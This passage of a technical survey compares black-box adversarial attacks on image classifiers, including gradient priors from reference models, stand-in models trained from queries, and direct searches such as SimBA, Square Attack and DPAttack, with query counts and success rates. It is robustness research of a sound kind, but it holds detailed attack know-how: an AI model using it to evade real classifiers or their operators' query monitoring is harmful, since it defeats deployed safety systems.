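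Liu and colleagues used 100 images for each dataset and model, plus another 1,000 ImageNet images for the vision transformer only. A hundred images are enough to support the large differences on birds, but the smaller ones, such as 2.94 against 2.51 on cars, are much less certain. The original attacks also sample the full space, so the table does not show how much of the gain could have come from low-frequency patterns, which need no preparation.

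The lower distortions are odd because Liu and colleagues ran every attack until it had nearly converged. The full space contains every perturbation that the decoder can produce, so a full-space attack that had found its best perturbation would do at least as well as a restricted one. The original attacks must have stalled or still been improving too slowly to notice. This makes little practical difference to the attacker, who cannot wait for the full-space search either.

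Shared ImageNet training does not fully explain why the directions transfer. The reference model was an ImageNet network, and the bird classifier in the table began as one before it was trained on birds. But Liu and colleagues also trained a bird classifier from scratch, and the median distortion for HopSkipJump on that classifier still fell from 1.81 to 0.58.

### A fresh gradient at every step

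A subspace prepared in advance has to work for every image, so it needs many dimensions, and the attacker must still search within it. A reference gradient at the current image is a single direction, and the attacker can recompute it after every step.

The Subspace Attack of Yan and colleagues borrows gradients through a small change to Bandits, the attack that carries an estimate v of the gradient from one round to the next. In each round, the attacker picks one of the reference models at random and uses its gradient r at the current image in place of the random vector that Bandits draws. The round's two queries determine how much of r to add to v. If r points the wrong way, the attacker subtracts it. If the target's loss hardly changes along r, v hardly changes either.

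Using one reference per round saves computation and seems to require almost no extra queries. When Yan and colleagues instead combined the gradients of all five CIFAR-10 references in every round, the mean query count fell only from 392 to 389, and the failure rate stayed at 0.3%.

On ImageNet, the references were three small ResNets, trained from scratch on 75,000 images that the targets had not seen in training. The attacks were untargeted, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. Means and medians cover successful attacks only:

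| Target | Attack | Mean queries | Median queries | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Bandits with tiles | 887 | 222 | 4.2% |
| Inception-v3 | Subspace Attack | 462 | 96 | 1.1% |
| PNAS-Net | Bandits with tiles | 1,437 | 552 | 12.1% |
| PNAS-Net | Subspace Attack | 680 | 160 | 4.2% |
| SENet | Bandits with tiles | 1,055 | 300 | 6.4% |
| SENet | Subspace Attack | 456 | 66 | 1.9% |

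The mean number of queries fell by about half and the median by more, even though Bandits already used tiles. If every failure counts as 10,000 queries, the mean on PNAS-Net falls from about 2,470 to 1,070. PNAS-Net is a useful test because its architecture came from an automated search and has little in common with a small ResNet.

This attack performed poorly compared with the spanning attack in the previous section, where its reference models were trained on only 1,000 images. Its advantage depends on having enough labelled data to train a passable classifier, or on finding one to download.

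Targeted attacks benefited less from the reference gradients. On a CIFAR-10 network, the median fell from 1,510 queries to 690, but the mean fell only from 5,003 to 4,360. The easier images needed far fewer queries, while the hard ones needed nearly as many as before.

### How far to trust the reference

Cheng, Dong and colleagues, in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, worked out how much of a reference gradient to mix into the probes. Their attack, P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free), is a version of RGF in which every probe leans towards the reference:

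u_b = √λ · r + √(1 − λ) · [ξ_b − (ξ_b·r)r]

The vector r is the reference gradient scaled to length 1, and ξ_b is a random vector of length 1. The square bracket removes the part of ξ_b that lies along r. The weight λ runs from 0, where the probes have no component along r, to 1, where every probe is r itself. Ordinary random sampling corresponds to λ = 1/m. As usual, the attacker multiplies each u_b by the slope along it and averages the results.

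The best λ depends on α, on the number of directions B and on m. Writing M for m + 2B − 2, Cheng and colleagues find

λ* = (1 − α²)(α²M − 1) / (2α²mB − α⁴mM − 1)

when α² lies between 1/M and (2B − 1)/M. Below this range λ* is 0, and above it λ* is 1. The weight rises with α and falls with B, because an attacker who can afford more probes has less need of the reference.

For B = 50 on a 224×224 image, the range is surprisingly narrow, from α = 0.0026 to α = 0.026. The lower end is the typical cosine between a single random vector and the true gradient, so a reference below it is no better than chance. Above the upper end, the attacker does best to skip the 50 queries and follow the reference. In between, a small λ is enough. At α = 0.018, where the reference is as good as 50 random directions, λ* is only about 0.02, because the parts of the probes along r add up in the average while the random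 parts mostly cancel.

The same effect means that a badly chosen weight wastes queries. With λ = 0.5, the average is almost parallel to r, so the attacker uses 50 queries and learns little beyond what the reference model already supplied.

The attacker does not know α but can estimate it. One extra query gives the slope along r, which is g·r. The attacker then estimates the gradient's length from the slopes along ten random unit vectors, using the fact that the average squared slope is ‖g‖²/m. Dividing the slope along r by this length gives α. Ten directions give the length only to within about a fifth, but Cheng and colleagues found this accurate enough. They repeat the length measurement only every ten steps because the length changes slowly.

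They used a ResNet-152 as the reference and attacked three ImageNet networks under an L2 limit, untargeted, with 50 directions per step and at most 10,000 queries. The table gives mean queries over successful attacks, with success rates in brackets:

| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF, no reference | 1,309 (97.7%) | 935 (99.8%) | 809 (99.5%) |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.5 | 1,119 (96.5%) | 1,075 (97.3%) | 990 (98.3%) |
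| P-RGF, optimal λ | 745 (98.1%) | 521 (99.8%) | 452 (99.6%) |
| RGF with tiles, no reference | 910 (99.1%) | 464 (100%) | 521 (99.8%) |
| P-RGF with tiles, optimal λ | 649 (99.1%) | 370 (99.7%) | 352 (99.6%) |

With the optimal weight, the reference model saved about 44% of the queries on all three networks. ResNet-50 did not benefit most, even though it belongs to the same family as the reference model. The weighting is essential, because with a fixed weight of 0.5 the attack needed more queries than plain RGF on two of the networks and succeeded less often on all three.

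The fourth row gives less support for borrowing gradients. Tiles alone, which need no preparation, did about as well as the reference gradient, slightly better on VGG-16 and somewhat worse on the other two models. But combining the two sources worked better than using either alone, so they seem to carry different information.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the cosine between the reference and target gradients falls as an attack proceeds. A plausible reason is that the early steps use up the directions in which the two models agree, leaving the attacker in a region where they differ. The optimal weight on the reference gradient falls with the cosine, so the attack gradually reverts to ordinary random sampling.

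### Borrowing the representation only

A reference model's gradient depends on its own classes. If the reference recognises cars and the target recognises birds, the reference has no loss that corresponds to the target's. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models*, get round this by using only the lower part of the reference network, which turns an image x into a shorter list of numbers z = h(x), its representation. They assume that the target's output is some unknown function of the same z. The chain rule then gives

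g = Jᵀ · ∂L/∂z

where J is the Jacobian matrix of h, whose entries state how fast each number in z changes with each pixel. The attacker can compute J exactly. Only ∂L/∂z is unknown, and it has far fewer entries than the image.

The attack, called EigenBA, probes along the right singular vectors of J, starting with the one that has the largest singular value. Suppose an image has three pixels, the representation has two numbers, and the rows of J are (2, 2, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Moving the image one unit along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the representation by 2.83, and moving it one unit along (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes it by 1.41. These two vectors are the singular vectors, and 2.83 and 1.41 are their singular values. The third pixel has no effect on the representation, so the attacker never changes it. Without knowing ∂L/∂z, the attacker should expect the loss to change twice as fast along the first vector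 as along the second. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, no other set of K orthogonal directions in the representation gives a larger expected change in the target's output for perturbations of the same size.

EigenBA does not estimate a gradient from these probes. It moves the image along one singular vector at a time, in whichever direction lowers the probability of the true class, and recomputes J after K vectors. Zhou and colleagues compared it with SimBA-DCT, which conducts the same kind of search along cosine patterns. For ImageNet, the reference was a ResNet-18 and the target a ResNet-50. For CIFAR-10, the reference had learned the classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset with a different set of labels. The means count each failed attack at the full query limit:

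| Attack | Untargeted queries | Untargeted L2 | Targeted queries | Targeted L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT, ImageNet | 1,056 | 3.08 | 5,437 | 6.61 |
| EigenBA, ImageNet | 518 | 3.62 | 4,140 | 7.93 |
| SimBA-DCT, CIFAR-10 | 440 | 0.575 | 830 | 0.777 |
| EigenBA, CIFAR-10 | 99 | 0.472 | 244 | 0.692 |

The CIFAR-10 result is the more convincing of the two. EigenBA used less than a third of the queries and produced smaller perturbations, even though its reference model had not been trained on the target's classes. On ImageNet, it halved the queries for untargeted attacks, but its perturbations were almost a fifth larger. A larger step size would presumably have reduced SimBA-DCT's query count too.

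The order of the singular vectors matters too. A baseline that uses the same ResNet-18 but changes randomly chosen entries of the representation needed 843 queries on ImageNet, while EigenBA needed 518.

### When the target returns only labels

P-RGF needs a number from every query, but with decision feedback the attacker has to work out how good the reference is from labels alone. Earlier attacks of this kind set the reference's weight by hand. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents Prior-OPT, an extension of Sign-OPT that sets the weight by measurement instead.

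Sign-OPT searches for the direction θ from the original image with the smallest distance d(θ) to the decision boundary, so a useful reference gradient is the gradient of the reference model's own d(θ). The attacker cannot differentiate the binary search that finds d(θ). Instead, the attacker follows θ until the reference model's label changes, which takes no queries to the target, and computes how the reference model's margin between the two classes changes with θ at that point. Ma and colleagues prove that this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the reference model's d(θ), because turning θ so that the margin shrinks also brings the boundary closer.

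The simplest way to use the result is to add it to the random directions and give it a weight of +1 or −1, according to a single query. This wastes a good reference, because it counts no more than each of the random vectors. For a 224×224 image, with 100 directions including the reference and α = 0.1, the random directions alone would give a cosine of about 0.02, and adding the reference this way raises it only to 0.03. Even a perfect reference would give only 0.1.

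Prior-OPT treats the two kinds of direction differently. It first combines the random directions into one vector, using one query for the sign of each. It then measures d by binary search along that vector and along each reference gradient, and weights them by the slopes it finds. With s references whose gradients are orthogonal, the expected squared cosine is approximately

α₁² + … + α_s² + (2/π)·B/m

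The last term is the contribution from labels alone, and the references add to it. In the example, the cosine is 0.10 instead of 0.03. A useless reference gets a weight near zero, so in theory it wastes only the queries used for its binary search.

In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-101, Sign-OPT reached a mean L2 distortion of 4.75 after 10,000 queries, while Prior-OPT reached 2.16 with one reference model and 1.61 with five. The gap was wider after 2,000 queries, when the mean distortion was 21.2 without a reference model and 7.1 with one.

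*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum to this family of attacks. Its method extrapolates the search's next direction from previous steps and estimates the gradient there. A second version, PARS-OPT, adds reference gradients and converges even faster.

### When the reference is a poor match

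The obvious objection to all these methods is that a reference gradient may simply be wrong for the target. Zhou and colleagues tested this by damaging a reference on purpose. They used an exact copy of a CIFAR-10 target as the reference for EigenBA and set a random share of its parameters to zero:

| Parameters kept | Reference accuracy | Mean queries | Success | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89% | 88 | 100% | 0.45 |
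| 80% | 78% | 130 | 99.7% | 0.46 |
| 70% | 69% | 195 | 99.9% | 0.56 |
| 60% | 35% | 382 | 99.1% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 28% | 700 | 92.1% | 0.95 |

SimBA-DCT needed 440 queries with an L2 of 0.58, so the reference stopped being useful when about 60% of its parameters were left. A fairly poor classifier can therefore still guide an attack well. However, a damaged copy of the target is an easy test, because what remains of it comes from the target. A separately trained model of the same accuracy might have much less in common with the target.

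Yan and colleagues tested a more realistic case, in which the reference models were trained on only 2,000 images. With these references, the Subspace Attack failed on 9.6% of CIFAR-10 images. Dropout cut the failure rate to 0.3% and the mean number of queries from 519 to 392, while adding random vectors to the reference gradients helped little. Dropout temporarily removes a random part of the reference network before computing its gradient. Each removal gives a slightly different gradient, so a few models can supply many directions. The attacker starts by removing 5% and increases the share every round up to 50%, which widens the search on images that are hard to attack. When the references were trained on the target's own 50,000 training images, dropout raised the mean from 59 queries to 111, so a well-matched reference needs less of this exploration.

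Prior-OPT and P-RGF rely on measurement instead, and the results are mixed. Ma and colleagues attacked a vision transformer with two references: a ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, and ConViT, which is a transformer like the target. These are the mean L2 distortions for untargeted attacks:

| References | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
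| None (Sign-OPT) | 51.1 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 42.8 | 22.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT | 26.5 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

With ResNet-50 as the only reference model, Prior-OPT did better than Sign-OPT at first but slightly worse by 5,000 queries. In theory, this should almost never happen, because Prior-OPT should beat Sign-OPT on an image of this size whenever α exceeds about 0.002, and even a random vector often exceeds that. But the formula compares estimates with the same number of random directions, not the same number of queries, and it leaves out the queries used for binary searches. Once the reference model helps little, those queries would be better used on random directions. Adding the better-matched ConViT made Prior-OPT clearly better than Sign-OPT.

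In targeted attacks on the same transformer, adaptive weighting did not stop the references from hurting the attack. After 20,000 queries, mean distortion was 8.3 for Sign-OPT, 11.1 for Prior-OPT with the ResNet-50, and 12.7 for Prior-OPT with ConViT added. The simple version, which weights every direction +1 or −1, reached 7.5 with both references. Part of the difficulty may be that a direction leading to the target class in one model need not lead to that class in another, so the attacker has to substitute a different class when computing the reference gradient. Measuring a reference's quality limits the damage in most of these experiments, but an attacker cannot rely on it in a long targeted attack.

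### Training a stand-in from queries alone

An attacker with neither a suitable reference model nor any images can still make a reference by copying the target. The attacker sends it synthetic images, records the labels, and trains a stand-in model to give the same answers. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *KOEnsAttack*, do this with two networks that learn side by side:

1. **Generate.** A generator network turns random noise into images. Its training rewards it for images that the two stand-ins spread over many classes.
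2. **Sharpen.** The attacker adjusts each image in small steps until the two stand-ins disagree about it. At least one of them must then be wrong, so the target's label is sure to be informative.
3. **Query and train.** The target labels the images, and both stand-ins learn to predict those labels. A penalty discourages them from giving similar scores to the remaining classes, so that they learn different things about the target. The attacker also keeps old images and reuses them in training, which takes no new queries.
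4. **Attack.** A white-box attack on the pair produces adversarial examples, which the attacker sends to the target.

The preparation needs no data and only decision feedback, but it takes millions of queries. These are the success rates with the strongest of the three white-box attacks they tried:

| Dataset | Training queries | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2 million | 97.5% | 92.9% |
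| CIFAR-10 | 3 million | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 million | 98.1% | 69.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4 million | 85.7% | 23.1% |

Yang and colleagues used considerably fewer queries than the best earlier method, which took 10 million to reach an untargeted success rate of 97.1% on CIFAR-100. Their method is worthwhile only for an attacker who wants to alter many images, because further adversarial examples take no queries to compute once the stand-ins exist. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who would otherwise use 5,000 queries per image saves queries only after the first 600 images.

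The targeted success rate drops steeply as the number of classes grows, and Tiny ImageNet images are only 64×64 pixels. To attack a 224×224 classifier with 1,000 classes, an attacker would probably do better to download a reference model, since pretrained ImageNet networks are freely available. Stand-ins are more useful against small, specialised classifiers for which no public model exists, as long as the operator does not detect or charge for the several million queries required.

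## The case for searching without a gradient estimate

An attacker who estimates a gradient uses most queries only to choose the next step. The NES attack makes 50 queries before each move, and none of those 50 images is an attempt to fool the classifier. In a direct search, the attacker changes the image, queries the result and keeps the change if it helped, so each query guides the search and also tests a possible adversarial image. If the decision boundary is close, many directions lead across it, and finding the best one may not be worth the extra queries.

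### One basis vector at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the idea to under 20 lines of code. Their attack, SimBA, uses score feedback, an orthonormal basis and a fixed step size s:

1. The attacker picks a basis vector q at random, without repeats, and queries the image with s·q added.
2. If the probability of the true class falls, the change stays.
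3. Otherwise the attacker tries subtracting s·q, and drops q if that does not help either.

If exactly one sign helps, testing a direction takes 1.5 queries on average, and Guo and colleagues measured 1.4 to 1.5. Because the steps are orthogonal, T steps of size s produce a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most s√T.

On a ResNet-50, the median untargeted attack took 944 queries with single pixels as the basis and 582 with low-frequency cosine patterns. For targeted attacks, the medians were 7,038 and 4,854. The success rate rose much faster than that of NES, with smaller average distortion. Guo, Frank and Weinberger had earlier measured a median of 22,389 queries for targeted NES attacks on the same kind of network. Their settings were different, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the gap is probably large.

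Such query counts depend on the step size s. If the loss is roughly linear, doubling s halves the number of steps and lengthens the perturbation by a factor of only √2. With Guo and colleagues' step of 0.2, 944 queries correspond to about 650 directions and an L2 norm of up to 5.1, just over the common limit of 5.

SimBA is also similar to gradient estimation. If the gradient stays constant during the attack, the perturbation after T directions is a sum of T orthonormal vectors, each with the sign of the slope along it. An attacker with decision feedback builds the same vector as a gradient estimate, and the vector's cosine with the gradient is about 0.80·√(T/m). At 1.5 queries per direction, Q queries give a cosine of about 0.65·√(Q/m), slightly less than the 0.71·√(Q/m) of paired probes. SimBA therefore gets no more information from a query than NES does. Its advantage presumably comes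 from testing every change at full size on the current image, where a slope measured with tiny probes may no longer hold.

### Searching the corners

Under an L∞ limit, the best step moves every coordinate by the full ε, so the attacker can search only the corners of the allowed range. The attacker then needs to find only the sign of each coordinate's change.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, do this by halving. Their attack, SignHunter, works as follows:

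1. The attacker chooses a starting set of signs and queries that corner.
2. The attacker flips all the signs, keeps the flip if the loss does not fall, and otherwise restores them.
3. The same rule applies to the first half of the coordinates, the second half, each quarter, each eighth, and so on down to single coordinates.

Suppose an image has four coordinates, the gradient is (4, 3, −2, −1), and the attacker first guesses that every sign is plus. Flipping all the signs lowers the loss, as does flipping only the first half. Flipping the second half gives (+, +, −, −), which matches the signs of the gradient, so the attacker finds them in four queries. If the gradient is (4, −3, 2, −1) instead, flipping either half lowers the loss because the slopes within each half have opposite signs. The attacker then has to flip coordinates one at a time and needs eight queries in total.

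Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that about 2m queries make the result at least as effective as one signed step with the true gradient, provided the measured differences reflect the slopes. For Inception-v3, that is more than half a million queries, so the guarantee is of little use at realistic budgets. Their experiments provide better evidence, comparing SignHunter with NES, Bandits and ZO-SignSGD, another gradient estimator, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Averaged over the datasets and both norms, with failures counted as 10,000 queries, SignHunter used 2.5 times fewer queries than the earlier attacks taken together and failed 3.8 times less often. Under an L∞ limit of 0.3, it fooled an MNIST network on every image with an average of 12 queries. SignHunter has no settings to tune, but Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned the other attacks on an artificial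 loss function instead of on the networks, which may have put those attacks at a disadvantage.

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced, is still simpler:

1. The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by +ε or −ε at random in every colour channel.
2. The attacker picks a square at a random position and resets it to +ε or −ε, with one random sign per channel.
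3. If the true class's lead over the other classes shrinks, the square stays. Otherwise the attacker discards it.
4. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, which halves their area eight times in 10,000 queries.

If the first squares cover 5% of a 224×224 image, they are 50 pixels wide, and the last are 3 pixels wide. Squares can overlap, so a later square can correct an earlier one. SimBA cannot undo a bad step this way, because all its later directions are orthogonal to that step. Under an L2 limit, the attacker moves part of the perturbation from one window of the image to another, keeping its L2 norm at the limit.

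Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than SignHunter in untargeted L∞ attacks on ImageNet networks. SignHunter had beaten NES and Bandits under this norm, so Square Attack's advantage over those two should be larger. In the covariance experiments by Sahu and colleagues, an attack without a gradient estimate also outperformed NES and Bandits.

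### Circles and triangles

With decision feedback, a search learns only whether the label is still wrong. SurFree, an attack that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, describe alongside their own, uses geometry to make up for this. Let d be the distance from the original image x to the current misclassified image, u the unit vector pointing that way, and v a random unit vector at right angles to u. The attacker tests images of the form

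x + d·cos θ · (u·cos θ + v·sin θ)

As θ varies, these images trace a circle whose diameter runs from x to the current image. If the boundary is a straight line in this plane, the boundary point nearest to x lies on the circle, because the lines from that point to x and to the current image meet at a right angle. A binary search over θ finds this point, and the distance from x shrinks from d to d·cos θ.

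Triangle Attack allows other angles. The original, the current image and the candidate form a triangle, with angle β at the original and α at the candidate. By the law of sines, the new distance is

d · sin(α + β) / sin α

When α is 90°, this distance equals d·cos β and the candidate lies on SurFree's circle. A larger α reduces the distance but makes the model more likely to classify the candidate correctly. The attacker therefore raises α slightly after each success and lowers it after each failure, staying within about 6° of 90°. If the smallest permitted turn fails in both directions, the attacker abandons the plane after two queries. The attacker also doesn't run a binary search back to the boundary after each step, because Wang and colleagues found that adding one made the attack worse.

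With 1,000 queries against a ResNet-101, Triangle Attack beat the next-best attack by 1.0, 7.5 and 13.0 percentage points under three distortion limits, which correspond to L2 norms of 38.8, 19.4 and 3.9 on a 224×224 image. Only the last of these is within the common limit of 5.

### Rays and educated guesses

Ray search applies SignHunter's halving when the attacker sees only labels. *RayS* (Chen, 2020) searches for the set of signs along which the boundary is closest to the original image. The attacker starts with all plus signs, measures the distance by binary search, and flips the signs in ever smaller segments of the coordinate list, keeping each flip that brings the boundary closer. ADBA, a later version, compares two flipped directions and so avoids measuring most distances precisely.

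Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model of all earlier queries to choose the next one. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) applies it with at most 1,000 queries. For an L∞ limit, the attacker searches over coarse grids of up to 18×18 values per colour channel, or 972 numbers, and enlarges each grid to the size of the image. For an L2 limit, the attacker searches over the weights of low-frequency waves. After five random trials, the attacker fits a Gaussian process, a model that predicts the outcome at every untried point and how uncertain that prediction is. The attacker then queries the point with the highest expected improvement and refits the model after each failure.

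The outcome is 0 if the label changes and −1 if it doesn't, and the attack stops at the first 0. The model therefore learns only from failures, so it can only steer the search away from places already tried. In effect, the method spreads its guesses well over a small space.

The attack works surprisingly often. On a ResNet-50 with an L∞ limit of 0.05, it succeeded on 67.5% of images, with a mean of 46 queries per success, while Sign-OPT succeeded on 10.3%, with a mean of 660. Under an L2 limit of 5, the attack succeeded on 20.1% of images, with a mean of 64 queries per success, and Sign-OPT on 13.7%, with a mean of 843. If each failure counts as 1,000 queries, the L2 means become about 810 and 980, which is a much smaller gap. For most images, the attack seems either to succeed within the first hundred queries or to fail.

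### Starting near the boundary

Ray search starts from all plus signs, whatever the image. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues published DPAttack, the attack mentioned earlier, which draws its first perturbation from the frequency statistics of small blocks of the clean image. The attacker keeps only the signs of this perturbation and searches in that direction for the boundary. The attacker then treats neighbouring coordinates with equal signs as a unit. It flips the signs of large groups of units, then smaller ones, and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer.

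With blocks of 8×8 pixels, a 224×224 image has about 11,000 units instead of 150,528 coordinates. The choice of starting direction alone makes a large difference. On a ResNet-50, the average L∞ distance to the decision boundary was 0.078 along the drawn pattern, 0.363 along Gaussian noise and 0.518 along RayS's starting direction.

The reason for this effect is less clear. Liu and colleagues argue that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in clean images. For brightness, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 on a vision transformer but only 0.03 on the ResNet-50, even though all their networks were most sensitive to the brightness channel.

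Besides the guarantee for the starting point, they prove that after any number of queries DPAttack has, on average, at least as many correct signs as a search that halves the coordinates blindly. The proof assumes that the gradient's signs form coherent blocks and that the starting pattern is right more often than wrong. In their own measurements, however, the largest 2% of gradient entries changed sign at almost every pixel in convolutional networks. The theorem also compares one search with another, so the case against gradient estimation rests on experiments. These are the success rates on 200 ImageNet images, for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with an L∞ limit of 0.05:

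| Attack | 50 queries | 200 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, estimates a gradient | 6.0% | 17.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| TtBA, estimates a gradient | 0% | 10.5% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 51.0% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 71.0% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 75.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

All three searches beat both gradient estimators at every budget shown. DPAttack's lead over the other searches is mostly in the first hundred queries, as expected from its better starting point.

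### The choice of directions remains

An attacker who doesn't estimate the gradient still has to decide which changes to try. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, classifies SimBA, Square Attack and three others as random search, and these attacks differ largely in which changes they try. SimBA draws them from an orthonormal basis, Square Attack from square patches, and one of the others from low-frequency cosines.

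Without some structure, a search becomes less efficient in high dimensions, just as a gradient estimate does. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search on a smooth loss eventually reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. Their bound depends on how well a typical change lines up with the gradient. For changes in uniformly random directions, that alignment is about 0.80/√m, so the bound on the number of queries grows in proportion to the dimension m. The geometric searches have the same problem. If the boundary is flat and its normal is at 45° to u, a random plane in the full space of a 224×224 image shortens SurFree's distance by only about 0.0003% on average.

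The experiments show how much the choice matters:

- For SimBA on a ResNet-50, 98% of low-frequency cosine directions had a sign that lowered the true class's probability, against 73% of single pixels.
- Triangle Attack met its strictest distortion limit on 3.0% of images when it searched in pixel space, 25.5% when it used cosines of all frequencies, and 51.5% with the lowest tenth.
- Replacing the Fourier waves with random vectors halved the success rate of Bayesian optimisation under an L2 limit of 20, from 66.7% to 33.3%.

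These gains are as large as many of the differences between searching and estimating gradients, but they do not all come from smooth patterns. Square Attack starts with sharp-edged, one-pixel-wide stripes because Andriushchenko and colleagues found that convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to them.

### When an estimate earns its queries

With score feedback and an L∞ limit, the evidence favours searching. Every corner of the L∞ ball changes each coordinate by the full permitted amount, so the attacker needs to find only the signs. An L2 limit is less favourable, because changing every pixel equally wastes distortion on pixels that hardly affect the loss. On ImageNet, an L2 limit of 5 lets SignHunter change each coordinate by about 0.01, a fifth of what the L∞ limit allows. Bandits was more efficient than SignHunter in this L2 setting at success rates of about 35% and above.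 Bandits also used tiles, which SignHunter did not, so part of its lead may come from the tiled directions instead of the gradient estimate.

The query budget matters more with decision feedback. HopSkipJump uses 100 probes for its first gradient estimate and more for each later one, so an attacker with 1,000 queries can complete only about five steps. A search can try hundreds of changes with the same budget. Shukla and colleagues tested how much of the difference comes from the subspace by restricting Sign-OPT to low-frequency waves. Under an L2 limit of 20, this raised its success rate from 43.5% to 56.0%, closing about half of the gap to Bayesian optimisation's 66.7%. Under a limit of 5, the rate barely changed. The search therefore has an advantage at 1,000 queries that the subspace doesn't explain, at least over Sign-OPT.

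That advantage shrinks as the budget grows. The L2 experiments of Liu and colleagues, with a limit of 5 on the same ResNet-50, include Tangent Attack, which estimates gradients:

| Attack | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, estimates a gradient | 5.5% | 8.0% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| Tangent Attack, estimates a gradient | 8.0% | 18.0% | 25.0% | 61.5% |
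| SurFree | 8.5% | 18.0% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| DPAttack | 18.0% | 32.0% | 44.5% | 63.5% |

By 5,000 queries, Tangent Attack had overtaken SurFree and trailed DPAttack by two percentage points, or four images out of 200. HopSkipJump's reported success rate of a tenth is hard to believe, because Chen, Jordan and Wainwright had measured a median L2 distance of 2.30 after 5,000 queries on a ResNet-50, which puts at least half the images within the limit. Liu and colleagues adjusted the number of probes per estimate to suit small budgets, which may have badly weakened HopSkipJump at larger ones. The L∞ table may understate its performance for the same reason. Nearly all such comparisons come from the inventors of a competing attack, and this one shows how much the results can depend on the settings they choose for the other attacks.

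For very small perturbations, gradient estimation eventually works better than searching without it. Near the closest point of the boundary, many directions each offer only a small improvement. Averaging over many probes can combine these improvements, while a search that tests one direction at a time finds hardly any worth keeping. Triangle Attack's smallest turn shortens the distance by about 2% when α is 90°, and its success rate under the strictest perturbation limit was at most 60% within 10,000 queries. The best of the older attacks reached 92% with 9,000. Wang and colleagues then used their search for the first 2,000 queries and QEBA's gradient estimates for the rest, and reached 95% with 7,000 queries.

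## Do useful directions share a small subspace?

A subspace prepared before the attack has to suit images and a target model that the attacker has not seen yet. It saves queries only if it holds more than its proportional share of the target's gradients at those images (ρ² > n/m). Papers on these attacks often describe gradients or perturbations as low-dimensional or low-rank, but they use the words for three different properties:

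- A single gradient has structure as an image, for example because neighbouring pixels have similar slopes.
- The gradients of every possible loss at one image span few dimensions.
- The gradients at many images, and of many models, lie largely in one small subspace.

Preparing a subspace is worthwhile only when the last property holds. Smooth patterns form the same subspace for every image, so a network whose gradients are all smooth has this property. Most other structure within a gradient, or among the gradients at one image, does not carry over to other images.

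### The Jacobian argument

Liu and colleagues support their low-rank attack with a proof that adversarial perturbations are low-rank. Let J(x) be the Jacobian of the classifier's C class scores, a matrix with one row per class and one column per input dimension. Row k is the gradient of the score for class k. Suppose the true class y leads the runner-up k by a margin M, and treat the scores as linear near x. A perturbation δ then changes the label once w·δ reaches M, where w is row k minus row y. The shortest such perturbation is

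δ = (M/‖w‖²) · w

which is a combination of two rows of J. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss is Jᵀv, where v contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each score. Every step of a gradient attack is therefore a combination of at most C rows. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes and 150,528 inputs, so all the gradients at one image lie in a subspace with at most 0.66% of the dimensions.

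The algebra is correct, but J depends on x, so bounding its rank at each image doesn't imply that the gradients at different images share a small subspace. For example, suppose a classifier has two classes whose scores are ½‖x‖² and a constant. The rows of its Jacobian are x and zero, so the rank is at most 1 at every image. The gradient of the margin at x points along x, so the gradients at 150,528 linearly independent images span the whole input space.

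For a linear classifier, J is the same everywhere, so the bound gives a common subspace. Liu and colleagues justify their linear approximation by treating a deep network as piecewise linear. But J is then constant only within one piece, and two photographs normally lie in different pieces. For an attacker with a fixed loss, the bound is also weaker than the fact that one gradient spans one dimension.

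The gradient changes more slowly close to a single image. Ilyas and colleagues found that gradients at successive steps stay correlated even when a single step has length 4.0, a typical limit for a whole perturbation. An attacker can therefore reuse gradient information from earlier steps, as Bandits does, but this does not help the attacker prepare for other images.

The Jacobian bound suits attacks that choose new directions at every image. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) presents GFCS (Gradient First, Coimage Second), which first tries a reference model's gradient at the current image, then samples from the coimage (row space) of that model's Jacobian. This leaves at most C dimensions to search at each image, but the rows of the reference model's Jacobian must still resemble those of the target's.

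### The rank of a perturbation as a picture

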